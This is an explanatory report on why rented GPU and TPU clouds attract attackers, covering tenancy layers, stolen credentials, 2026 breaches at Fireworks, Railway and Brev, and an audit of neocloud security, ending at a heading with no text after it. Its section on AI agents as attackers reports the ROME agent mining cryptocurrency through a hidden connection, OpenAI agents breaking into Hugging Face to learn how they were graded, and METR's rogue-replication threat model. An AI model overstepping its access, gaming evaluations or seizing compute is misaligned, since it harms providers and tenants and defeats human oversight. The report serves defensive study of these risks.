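# Why cloud GPU and TPU services attract attackers, and how shared software exposes many data centres at once

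## How accelerators are rented and who controls each part

A cloud GPU or TPU service rents out AI accelerators over the internet. These are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Companies and researchers rent them to train AI models and to run finished ones. Buying them is expensive. One Nvidia Blackwell GPU costs more than an average car and uses more energy than a family home, according to *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (2026), an analysis by Nanos, Shan and Cheang from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

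The provider rents out the accelerators and runs the machines that contain them, and its customers are called tenants. Tenants often share a network, and sometimes a server or even a chip. The safety of this sharing depends largely on who controls each part of the machine, which varies with what the tenant has rented.

### One rental from start to finish

A small company that wants to adapt a freely available language model to its own documents might start by opening an account with a provider and adding a payment method. It then uses the provider's web console to choose the type and number of accelerators, a location and some storage. A script can make the same request through the provider's programming interface (API), using a secret string called an API key. Anyone who copies the key can do whatever the provider allows that key to do.

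Providers quote prices per GPU-hour, but the bill also covers storage, network traffic, the machines that manage the cluster, and support. Customers can rent by the hour or sign contracts of up to three years. Hourly rental can be hard to find. In early 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

The provider then hands over one of the following:

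- a container, which is a packaged program that the operating system keeps apart from others on the same server;
- a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with an operating system of its own;
- a bare server, also called bare metal, which is the whole physical machine.

Larger tenants receive a cluster of many servers joined by a fast network, along with software that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. This software is usually Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, or Kubernetes, which manages containers.

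The tenant logs in remotely, typically through SSH or a notebook. SSH is an encrypted connection that opens a command line on the distant machine, and a notebook is a web page for writing and running code. The tenant then copies in its documents and the model, installs what it needs and starts the job. The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, so that the tenant does not lose days of work in a crash.

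While a job runs, the provider monitors the hardware. Accelerators fail often enough that, according to Nanos and colleagues, experienced operators of clusters with more than 4,000 GPUs keep 2 to 6 percent of their servers in reserve to replace any that break. When the job ends, the tenant downloads the result and releases the machine. The provider should then erase the disks and the accelerators' memory, and check the firmware after a bare-server rental, because the next tenant will use the same hardware.

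### The layers beneath the job

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. Users and administrators enter through the access zone, jobs run in the computing zone, data is kept in the storage zone, and staff run everything from the management zone. The software in the computing zone is layered. Each layer can usually read and change whatever runs above it, so an attacker gains more by reaching a lower layer.

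PyTorch and TensorFlow are **AI frameworks**, collections of ready-made parts for building, training and running models. The tenant chooses and installs them. Frameworks need no special rights on the machine, but code inside them can read everything the job can, including the training data, the model and any passwords the tenant has left accessible.

**Container.** The job and its framework are usually packaged together in a container image, a file that holds the program and the libraries it depends on. Tenants build images themselves or download them from public collections.

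**Container toolkit.** By default, a container has no access to the accelerator. The container toolkit, a helper program on the host server, connects a container to the accelerator and the matching driver files when the container starts. Nvidia and AMD each publish a toolkit for their own chips. The toolkit needs administrator rights on the host to do this, and the tenant chooses what is in the container.

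**Kernel and driver.** The kernel is the core of the operating system. It allocates memory, opens files, and starts and stops programs, and it has nearly unlimited power over the software on its machine. The operating system controls the accelerator through the driver, which runs largely inside the kernel and has the same power. Libraries such as Nvidia's CUDA run on top of the driver, and frameworks call them to do arithmetic.

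Where a provider rents out virtual machines, a **hypervisor** runs them on the physical server and keeps them isolated from each other. It has more privilege than any kernel inside those machines. The provider controls it, and tenants have no legitimate way to change it.

**Server firmware and BMC.** Firmware is software stored in the hardware. A server's main firmware (UEFI, or BIOS on older machines) prepares the hardware and loads the operating system. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the motherboard. According to Guo and Tomlinson, administrators can use it to remotely switch the server on and off, change its firmware settings, install firmware updates and control how it boots. The BMC works independently of the operating system and should be reachable only over a separate management network.

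**Network card.** An ordinary card moves data in and out of the server. Some providers install a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processor and operating system. They put their security rules on the DPU, where the tenant cannot access them.

Training a large model takes many accelerators that constantly exchange intermediate results over a cluster network. Nvidia's NVLink joins the accelerators within a server or rack, and InfiniBand or a fast form of Ethernet joins the racks. These networks support remote direct memory access, in which one server reads or writes another's memory without going through the second server's operating system. This saves time, but that operating system does not check each transfer, so the network has to keep tenants apart. InfiniBand's basic tool for this is the partition key, a number that a central program called the subnet manager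 assigns to each network port. A port accepts only packets that carry a matching key.

The **management plane** is the set of systems the provider uses to start, configure, monitor and repair its machines. It includes the software behind the web console, the job schedulers, the monitoring tools and the network that leads to the BMCs. An administrator of the management plane may control all of the provider's machines, while a tenant's kernel controls only one.

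The layers also depend on one another's versions. In *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) describe how a provider prepares a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs. Staff first connect the BMCs of 18 compute units and 9 switch units. They install a matched set of firmware on every component at once, test the links between the GPUs, and only then load the operating system, with drivers that exactly match the firmware. This takes from nine hours to several days. A provider therefore cannot always replace a faulty driver or firmware version without also changing the versions that must match it.

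### What the tenant controls in each kind of rental

A container is a group of ordinary programs running on the host's kernel. The kernel gives the group its own view of the files, the network and the list of running programs, and limits how much memory and processor time it can use. All containers on a host share one kernel, so when a program in any of them opens a file or uses the accelerator, its request goes to the same kernel and driver that serve the others. If a mistake in that code lets a tenant take over the kernel, the tenant controls the host and every other container on it. Security researchers call this a container escape. It matters in practice because a common GPU server holds eight accelerators, and a tenant who rents one leaves seven for other people to rent.

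Each virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles requests from its programs. A tenant can administer, crash or corrupt that kernel and still affect only its own virtual machine. To reach a neighbour, an attacker would need a further flaw in the hypervisor or the shared hardware. Providers can still give a virtual machine nearly the full speed of the chips by assigning whole accelerators and network cards directly to it. The tenant then runs the accelerator's driver inside the virtual machine.

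On a bare-metal server, the tenant is administrator of the physical machine, with no hypervisor. The tenant can replace the kernel, load any driver and send commands straight to the disks, accelerators and network card, including commands that rewrite their firmware if the provider has not blocked them. No other tenant shares the server at that moment, so a kernel flaw does not directly endanger anyone else, but other users of the network and whoever rents the server next are at risk. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attacks on UEFI firmware become feasible when bare-metal rental gives an attacker full access to a server, and that a firmware implant can survive wiping the operating system and replacing the disk.

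| Layer | Container | Virtual machine | Bare server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and container image | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Container toolkit, kernel, driver | Provider; all containers on the host share them | Tenant, inside its own machine | Tenant |
| Hypervisor | Provider, if there is one | Provider | None |
| Firmware and BMC | Provider | Provider | Provider, but the tenant may be able to reach them |
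| Network card | Provider | Provider, unless assigned to the tenant | Tenant for an ordinary card, provider for a DPU |
| Cluster network and management plane | Provider | Provider | Provider |

In the table, whoever controls a layer can change it but does not necessarily maintain it. Many tenants with full control of a machine keep the driver and toolkit that the provider installed. So when Nanos and colleagues rate providers, they ask whether drivers and firmware are up to date and how the providers patch them.

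Even the best-rated providers use different designs. CoreWeave and Oracle favour bare-metal servers for speed, so they must move networking, storage and security functions onto DPUs, an approach Amazon popularised with its Nitro system. Nebius and Crusoe use lightweight virtual machines, which vendors say start faster and separate tenants more cleanly. Providers can also layer one form of rental inside another. At Nebius, a tenant can use Slurm on top of Kubernetes, inside virtual machines that a second, internal Kubernetes cluster manages. A tenant who receives "a container" may or may not have a virtual machine's protection around it, and the web console may not make this clear.

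### Who the providers are

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, and accelerators are one of their many products. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 26, 19 and 16 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, which was worth $168 billion that quarter, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). These figures cover all types of cloud service, so they show the companies' size rather than their share of rented accelerators. Unlike most providers, Google rents out an accelerator it develops itself, the TPU.

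Neoclouds are newer providers that specialise in renting out GPUs. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) estimates that their combined revenue passed $25 billion in 2025, with $9 billion of it in the last quarter. The best known, CoreWeave, took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 168 percent from a year earlier, according to Dina (2026) in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Amazon's cloud business reported more than twelve times as much for the same period. By the second quarter of 2026, nine neoclouds were among the 40 largest cloud providers, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026).

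Many smaller companies also rent out GPUs. SemiAnalysis counted 124 GPU providers in October 2024, 169 in March 2025 and 209 in November 2025. Nanos and colleagues rated 84 of the 209 and estimated that these made up 95 percent of the market by volume, so the other 125 share about 5 percent. Several of the newer providers were Bitcoin miners that moved into GPU rental because they already had sites with cheap power.

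Marketplaces and resellers rent out machines that other companies run. The customer sees only one brand, but another company may control the kernel, the firmware and the management plane. When Nanos and colleagues looked up who owned the internet addresses of machines they had rented from smaller providers, many belonged to Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. A rental can involve more than two companies. Brev, a rental website that Nvidia bought, offers machines from clouds such as Verda, apparently through the software of a third company, Shadeform. Hyperscalers also rent from other companies. Microsoft has signed a 200-megawatt deal for GPUs at the Texas site of IREN, a Bitcoin miner turned neocloud.

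An inference service sells a model's output rather than access to machines. Customers send prompts to an API and get back text or images without logging in to a server. Many of these services rent their accelerators from a cloud provider, so they are tenants themselves while serving thousands of their own customers. To keep the chips busy, they run requests from many customers through the same loaded copy of a model. Noor, Rafee and colleagues explain in *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) that loading a model takes from tens of seconds to minutes, which is a strong reason not to give each customer a separate copy. The cloud provider may see a single tenant even when the prompts come from thousands of people.

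### How flaws are named and scored

A vulnerability is a mistake in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is a working way to use one, often a short program. A patch is a corrected version of the faulty part, and it protects a machine only after someone installs it.

Publicly known vulnerabilities get an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, made up of "CVE", a year and a serial number. Each CVE refers to a flaw in a product, regardless of how many copies are in use, so one CVE can apply to a single server or to machines at a hundred providers. Flaws in a provider's own internal software often receive no CVE because customers have nothing to install. CVE counts are therefore a better measure of flaws in software that many companies share than of flaws in any one company's console.

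The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10, with 7.0 and above counting as high and 9.0 and above as critical. The base score, which most announcements quote, is higher when an attack works over a network and requires no special skill or luck, no account and no help from the victim. It also rises with the harm to the secrecy, correctness and availability of data. It leaves out how many machines have the flaw and whether anyone is exploiting it.

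The base score has a further weakness for rented accelerators. A flaw scores lower if the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. That requirement is a real obstacle on a company's private server, but a provider that rents out containers sells that ability to anyone who opens an account.

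## What an attacker gains from a GPU cloud

An attacker who gets into a GPU cloud can gain computing time, model weights, training data and prompts, credentials for other systems, control over the answers an inference service returns, or the ability to disrupt service. Each of these gains attracts different people, and the evidence for some gains is much better than for others.

Two intrusions in October 2026 yielded four of the six. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the victim, Fireworks AI, as a Californian inference provider with more than 10,000 customers. On October 6 Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials. On October 23 criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they went through that company to reach the machines and run their own workload.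 Fireworks blames a group that resells stolen access to AI models, though *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that this is the company's own claim. Intruders have also breached NHN Cloud, a South Korean provider, and Nvidia's Brev.

### Computing time

Stolen computing time is worth roughly what the thief would otherwise have paid for it, which is the number of accelerators times the hourly price of each times the hours held. Ji, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Bit2Watt*, cite 2025 price guides that range from $0.39 to $2.99 per GPU-hour. The upper figure comes from a guide to Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU. A day of computing on 1,000 GPUs is worth $71,760 at the upper price and $9,360 at the lower.

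H100 rental rates have risen since then. Contrary Research reports that the rise began in 2026, even though the chip is four years old, and that brokers informally put demand at 50 times supply. So $71,760 is probably a low estimate for late 2026.

How long an attacker holds GPUs matters as much as how many they hold. Ten GPUs held for 100 days provide the same GPU time as 1,000 held for one day, and the owner is much less likely to notice that ten are missing.

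The thief's income depends on how he uses the chips. One option is to mine cryptocurrency, which means running calculations that a currency's network rewards with new coins, but this earns far less than the chips' rental price. GPUs cannot compete with the specialised chips that Bitcoin miners use, and Ethereum, once the main currency mined on GPUs, ended mining in September 2022. Smaller currencies remain, but anyone with a gaming card can mine them, and new miners tend to join until the reward barely covers the electricity.

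By a rough estimate, mining cryptocurrency on GPUs earns far less than renting them out. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, or 16.8 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $1.68 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If mining earned twice the cost of the electricity, 1,000 H100s would bring in about $3,400 a day, less than 5 percent of their rental value. Thieves still have reasons to mine, because they pay for neither the chips nor the power and need no customers.

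Reselling access to AI models pays better. In LLMjacking, thieves steal API keys or other language-model service credentials and sell access through unofficial gateways, while the victim gets the bill. Google's threat analysts and its security company Mandiant described this trade on November 2, 2026. They found that it can cost a victim up to $100,000 in a single day and that some organisations have lost as much as $1 million in total, according to the Chinese-language report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). A reseller presumably earns less than the victim loses, since buyers expect a discount. But $100,000 a day is more than the rental value of 1,000 H100s, and the thief needs only a key, not control of a server.

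Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, connect recent attacks on neoclouds and inference providers with Anthropic's efforts against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. A plausible link is that buyers who can no longer get enough answers through official accounts will pay for stolen ones.

### Model weights, training data and prompts

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's permission. Training can cost many millions of dollars, but an attacker can copy the weights in one file transfer. Rival companies and intelligence services could use stolen weights directly, and extortionists could threaten to publish them. The loss is permanent, because patching the server does not recover the stolen copy.

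*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), another Chinese-language account, reports that the Fireworks intruders reached a few customers' unfinished weights and fragments of their datasets. An unfinished model is usually worse than the final one, but a checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as good. No theft of a leading AI lab's finished weights from a rented cluster is publicly known.

Training data and prompts can contain medical records, source code, business plans and anything else that people give to an AI system. This data interests competitors, spies, identity thieves and extortionists. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to classify its customers' AI chats. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported on November 2 that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. On November 6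 Fireworks warned that the intruders might have accessed customer data too. On November 8 it confirmed the final set of accessed data, which included transcripts of real chats. The incident affected fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces.

Most of the transcripts had no label identifying their author or source. The text itself can still reveal someone's identity or a password, so Notion told affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted into a chat.

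杨 reports that Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or outputs had leaked from its inference service, which does not retain them by default. Both accounts could be true if Notion's chats were in a stored dataset. Deleting prompts after answering them removes only the inference service's copy. Customers often keep other copies, for example to analyse product use or to train the next model.

### Credentials that open other systems

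AI jobs read data from storage, download code, and write results to databases, so the machines that run them accumulate passwords and keys for other systems. For many attackers, these are the most useful things to steal, because each one may give access to a system that holds something more valuable.

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that two of Fireworks' customers were harmed in this way. One was Uber, which had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in. An attacker logged in with Fireworks' valid credentials and read Uber drivers' licence data without setting off Uber's alerts. State filings list nearly 7,900 people so far, according to *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026), but Uber has given no total.

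The second customer was Cursor, which makes a code editor. It had given Fireworks a key to an online storage area for traces, the step-by-step records of its coding agents' work. Some traces still contained credentials. Those credentials led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the copy of the extension marketplace that Cursor keeps for its users. David recommends that companies limit what each key they give a vendor can open and which networks can use it, and practise cutting a vendor off quickly.

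The attacker reached Uber's licence data and Cursor's marketplace, neither of which had anything to do with accelerators, because an AI provider held the keys to them. A stolen key works until someone replaces it, so repairing the provider's servers does not cut off this access.

### Control over an inference service's answers

An attacker who controls an inference server could change its answers as well as read its prompts. Fraudsters could alter payment details in a generated invoice, and propagandists could slant answers on political topics. The most direct danger is to the many programmers who now use coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on the programmer's computer. Some programmers let the agent run commands without asking first, so an altered answer could install malware on their computers.

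In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) raise the possibility that an attacker could tamper with a language model's answers. They tested 32 clusters at 25 providers. At one provider that separated its tenants poorly, they found that another tenant was a well-known inference company selling to the public. Its customers had no way to know how exposed their prompts were. The testers did not alter anyone's answers, and no attack of this kind is publicly known. Such an attack would be hard to spot because language models give varied answers to the same question anyway, and an attacker could tamper with only one customer's answers.

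### The power to disrupt

Whoever controls a cluster can stop its jobs, delete its checkpoints, or encrypt its storage. Extortionists would do this for a ransom, and rivals or hostile states might do it to delay a competitor's model. No intruder is publicly known to have deliberately shut down a GPU cloud, but other attacks can also cause disruption. After its breach, Fireworks temporarily switched off large-batch inference and customers' ability to upload and download training datasets themselves. Notion stopped using Fireworks and disabled the feature that had depended on it.

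A more unusual form of disruption would not require a break-in. Ji and colleagues argue that a paying tenant could disturb the electricity supply by rapidly switching many GPUs between heavy work and near-idleness, which makes their power use fluctuate. They call this attack Bit2Watt.

The researchers measured the first step in their laboratory at Zhejiang University on six Nvidia models, from the RTX 2080 gaming card to the A100 data-centre GPU. The power draw of a single chip swung by 103 to 355 watts, between 1,200 and 6,000 times a second. A purpose-built program gave precise control over the timing. Hiding the pattern inside the training of a language model gave larger but slower swings, and less control.

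In a second experiment, which did not include an attack, the researchers changed the incoming voltage of a server room with about 100 GPUs by more than 10 percent, and the room's power use changed by only about 1 percent. To keep its power constant, the equipment draws more current when the voltage drops. This pulls the voltage down further, which could amplify a disturbance.

The researchers ran the attack on a small test system of six GPUs and some household appliances. The system drew about 8 kilowatts and got roughly 40 percent of its power from simulated solar panels. The computers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest fluctuations in power, but the backup power system turned part of them into slower ones. The ripple in the backup system's internal voltage rose from 0.45 to 2.82 percent, above the recommended limit.

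The larger tests were all simulations. In a model of a 1-megawatt local grid with 90 percent of its power from sources such as solar panels, 1,000 manipulated GPUs raised the distortion of the electric current to 46.8 percent, above the 13 percent guideline that the researchers use. Oscillations in the grid also grew over time instead of dying out. In a simulation of a European transmission network, a disturbance equal to 2 percent of the load caused a chain of failures that cut off about 81 percent of that load.

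The local-grid model assumes that all 1,000 GPUs switch at the same moment, which real GPUs would not do. The researchers calculate that timing errors of about 100 microseconds would weaken the combined swing by a fifth at 2,000 cycles a second. An attacker could compensate with more GPUs, but they would need to be close together on the same electrical supply. There is good evidence that ordinary programs can make GPUs' power use fluctuate quickly, and some evidence that this strains a small backup power system, but the blackouts have occurred only in a model.

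The attack would be cheap to try, since ten minutes on 1,000 GPUs costs about $500 at $2.99 per GPU-hour. Routine monitoring could also miss it, because the rack-level power meters in the study took only one reading a second, which averages out thousands of power swings.

### AI agents as attackers

So far, all these attackers have been people. An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as running programs, might also target a GPU cloud to run more copies of itself on the accelerators.

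The research group METR examined this idea in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024. In its scenario, a developer first loses control of a capable model, for instance because someone steals the weights. Copies of the model then operate as agents that nobody controls. They earn money, perhaps through online fraud, and spend it on accelerators to run more copies. Finally, they spread over many hidden sites so that the authorities cannot shut them all down.

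METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated that such agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 percent of the market in business email scams. However, every step in the sequence has to work, and the authors disagreed about how much attention the threat deserved. METR gave it lower priority than other threats.

In that scenario the agents mostly pay for their hardware. In a 2026 online post, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and predicted that the next agents to go rogue successfully will instead try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. He also urged neoclouds to improve their security substantially and companies with strong security models to help them. MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack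 Neocloud GPUs* summarises the post.

Tests by Nanos and colleagues support the first half of his warning. They found serious weaknesses at several neoclouds using only flaws and configuration errors that were already public. The second half is a prediction that depends on an agent wanting more computing power. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* offers a reason why one might. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and in METR's more recent tests agents often cheated on the hardest ones. An agent that tends to cheat might take extra accelerators because they help with its task, even if it has no wish to survive or spread.

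*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the closest documented case, which involved ROME, an agent that its developers trained on Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to explore the internal network and patterns typical of cryptomining. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

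The logs showed that the agent, ROME, had opened a hidden connection from a server to an outside address and used GPUs meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, without being prompted to do either. The developers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. ROME misused machines that its developers had already given it, but did not break into another provider or copy itself.

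There are signs that other agents have targeted outside systems. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models and recruited other agents into a cryptomining operation. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

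Agents have broken into other companies' systems, and one has mined cryptocurrency on GPUs it was not supposed to use for that. No agent is publicly known to have seized a GPU cloud and run copies of itself there. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) similarly separates break-ins and break-outs by AI, which have already happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical, though perhaps near. The security experts interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think established security measures can largely control such agents. For a provider, the practical difference may be small, because a neocloud that keeps human thieves away from its management plane also makes Sutskever's scenario harder.

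### Are GPU clouds unusually attractive targets?

A thief who only wants computing time may not need to break in. He can open an account with stolen payment details, use the accelerators and leave before the card's owner disputes the charge. This takes less skill than an intrusion, but it works best for small amounts, because a provider is likely to check a new customer who asks for 1,000 GPUs and may want a contract or payment in advance. In a shortage like that of early 2026, there may also be nothing to rent, which makes breaking in more attractive.

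Large thefts are also easy to detect. A tenant notices when 1,000 GPUs stop doing its work, and the provider can see unfamiliar jobs and network traffic. Fireworks detected the unauthorised workload on the same day, and a firewall exposed ROME. Smaller thefts are more likely to go unnoticed, because a thief who used a few idle chips would not slow anyone's work. A misconfigured system at one provider let Nanos and colleagues see how busy other tenants' GPUs were, and many were idle.

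Other targets also offer data and money, sometimes much more than a GPU cloud does. Ordinary clouds hold customer records, source code and passwords, and Uber's licence data would have been worth stealing wherever Uber kept it. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost $6.34 billion in 2026, according to Nanos and colleagues. At $2.99 an hour for each GPU, an attacker would have to hold 1,000 H100s for more than 240 years to match that amount.

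The claim that GPU clouds are especially attractive to attackers is strongest for inference providers. Their product is easy to resell, a single stolen key can run up a large bill, and the same company may hold its customers' data, unfinished models and credentials. The claim is also fairly strong for a poorly defended neocloud during a shortage of accelerators, especially if the attacker wants to use them himself. For a thief who wants cash or personal records, a GPU cloud is just one of many possible targets.

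## Remote access, shared dashboards and control software

A rented accelerator has to be reachable over a network because its tenants and the provider's staff are usually somewhere else. The staff also manage thousands of machines, too many to install software on or restart by hand. A company can keep its own cluster on a closed internal network, but a provider that accepts customers through a website has to leave at least some of its systems open to the internet.

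An outsider can try to get in through a tenant's login, the provider's programming interfaces, or the provider's own administrative access. A stolen tenant login usually exposes only one customer, but an administrator key may expose them all.

### Three ways into a rented machine

Tenants mostly log in through SSH with a pair of matching keys. The server stores the public key, and the tenant keeps the private key on their own computer. When the tenant connects, their computer proves that it has the private key without sending it. An eavesdropper learns nothing useful, but anyone who copies the private key file can log in as the tenant and take over the rented machine, including any data and passwords on it. Other tenants are safe as long as the barriers between tenants hold.

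Intruders get through a programming interface with a stolen API key or by exploiting a flaw in the interface itself.

Thieves can start using a stolen API key within minutes. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), of the cloud security company Wiz, traced two keys that belonged to companies whose vendor had suffered a breach. The keys gave access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tried each key with a single request, during a one-minute sweep that tested stolen keys from several organisations. For the next few days the keys carried only light traffic, apparently from a program checking that they still worked. The attackers then used one key heavily, making about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, of which about 90 percent succeeded, before it stopped working for them.

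The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 started with a flaw in an interface that anyone could use to upload data. According to Nanos and colleagues, OpenAI's agents uploaded a dataset with a specially written description, and the program that processed it returned its own credentials and source code. The agents used these to find a way to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. By July 11, two days after they started, they had reached the management plane and had administrator rights over several of the company's Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face had no rule on these clusters to reject containers configured to run with special privileges on the host.

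Administrative access covers the management plane and the staff's own SSH keys, and it can be very broad. Nanos and colleagues learned that a single company key at one provider gave passwordless administrator access to every machine in the cluster.

Attackers who cannot get past a tenant's defences can sometimes get in through its cloud provider, so a tenant can lose data even if it protects its own passwords perfectly. On October 24, criminals reached Fireworks' research machines by first attacking the cloud company that hosted them.

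### Many customers' keys in one place

Platforms often store credentials for thousands of customers together because their software has to use them automatically. Railway is a well-documented example, although it hosts applications in general and does not specialise in GPUs. Its customers store settings called variables, which can include passwords and API keys, and Railway passes these to their programs.

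On October 20, 2026, an intruder combined several flaws to move through Railway's systems and decrypted variables from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). Those workspaces were at most 1.85 percent of the total, which implies that Railway has more than five million. Railway's engineers noticed the intrusion six and a half hours after the first exploit. Encryption gives limited protection in such a case, because the platform must be able to decrypt the variables to use them, and an intruder with enough control over the platform may be able to do the same.

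The harm can then spread to anything the stolen credentials give access to. Read and McCarthy mention a social media report that thieves used keys stored at Railway to take about $371,000 in cryptocurrency, though they call such reports anecdotal.

Railway was one of at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents in October. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI all traced theirs to stolen credentials, and Zeabur is shutting down because of its breach. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs that a swarm of AI agents had attacked them. Read and McCarthy found no single vulnerability or software dependency that linked the incidents, but they found that stored credentials were a common target, especially ones that gave access to AI models.

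### The Brev breach

Nvidia's rental website, Brev, joined the list on November 2. Brev sets up SSH keys for reaching the machines that its customers rent.

Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* describes Nvidia's notice to affected customers. Nvidia had found unauthorised activity on Brev between October 4 and October 20, 2026. It warned that the intruders might have obtained information stored there, including the SSH keys that Brev had set up. Nvidia replaced those keys on customers' machines and said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

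Nvidia has fixed the vulnerability but has not disclosed how the attackers got in or how much they accessed, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026), a Hungarian news report. So it is unclear whether they copied any keys, or how many customers' machines those keys would have opened.

Nvidia's finding is reassuring only if it had good records to search. A login with a copied key looks much like an ordinary one. Many of the machines belong to other cloud companies, and a tenant who releases a machine may delete its login records along with everything else. Sixteen days is also a long time, given that the thieves in the Bedrock case tested their keys within half an hour. Replacing a key blocks logins with the old one but does not remove software that an intruder has already installed. The Brev keys may have been exposed, but nobody has publicly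 reported a break-in to a rented GPU through them.

### How SemiAnalysis tested 25 providers

Breached companies tend to publish little about their mistakes. The best public evidence about how neoclouds set up their systems comes from the audit that Nanos and colleagues published in August 2026.

The team tested 32 clusters supplied by 25 providers between April and July 2026, while preparing the third edition of SemiAnalysis' ClusterMAX ratings. It used the clusters as a customer would, and interviewed providers and their customers about parts of the system that a customer cannot see. It also made lighter checks at many smaller providers that offered only single machines.

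The testers looked only for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. In most cases they compared the version of a program with the oldest version its maker considered safe, or checked whether the provider had configured a system properly. They wrote working demonstrations of some of the more serious problems, partly with the help of AI models. They reported every finding to the affected provider. Before publishing, they either received written confirmation of a fix or verified the fix themselves.

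The problems found included open BMC networks, DPUs that tenants could reach, badly configured network keys, outdated container toolkits, and slow patching. Two cases involved the software that providers use to monitor and control their clusters.

SemiAnalysis sells research and rates providers, so it benefits when customers worry about choosing the wrong one. The article also advertises the coming ratings and a free checking tool. When some providers responded slowly or with hostility, the testers told those providers' customers and investors about the problems, which gave the providers a strong reason to cooperate. One provider's marketing team twice pressed SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about an earlier finding. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the month of the test.

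The 25 providers had agreed to be tested for a public rating, so they were not a random sample. Some may have prepared their best machines. Others may have supplied clusters that were less secure than usual, and one provider blamed a missing security setting on its rush to get the cluster to the testers. The sample could therefore make neoclouds look either safer or less safe than they are.

The audit also looked for weaknesses, not past intrusions. It can show that one tenant could have read another's data at a certain provider, but not whether anyone did. Its title, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, is a judgement by experienced testers, and the audit does not measure how often breaches occur.

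### A dashboard that hid data only on the screen

One provider gave its tenants a monitoring dashboard built with Grafana, a program that draws charts. The data came from Prometheus, which collects and stores measurements from many machines. The testers had four servers at this provider, but their dashboard also showed a server that belonged to another tenant.

The testers reported this and kept looking. The dashboard was fetching its data from Prometheus with an API key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. Grafana separated tenants' data only by choosing what to display. When the testers sent requests directly to Prometheus, they got data about all the other tenants, including banks, telephone companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where the testing took place. The provider fixed the problem within a week.

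The data showed how busy each GPU was, how full each storage directory was, and how many requests the tenants' inference services were handling. It included the names of projects and containers, and measurements from firewalls and network switches. If a tenant was reselling its GPUs, the testers could see that tenant's customers. They also found administration pages on other tenants' machines that may have had a known flaw. They did not test these pages because they had no such machine of their own to attack.

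Nanos and colleagues do not list model weights or training data among what they found, but a thief could still have used the information to pick a valuable target, find its storage directories and see which GPUs were idle. Logs can also contain passwords that a program has printed by accident.

A safer design would give each tenant a different key and have the database check what that key may read. An error in the dashboard would then affect only a tenant's view of its own data. An error in one key might expose another tenant's data but would not automatically expose everyone's.

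### From one tenant to another through Kubernetes

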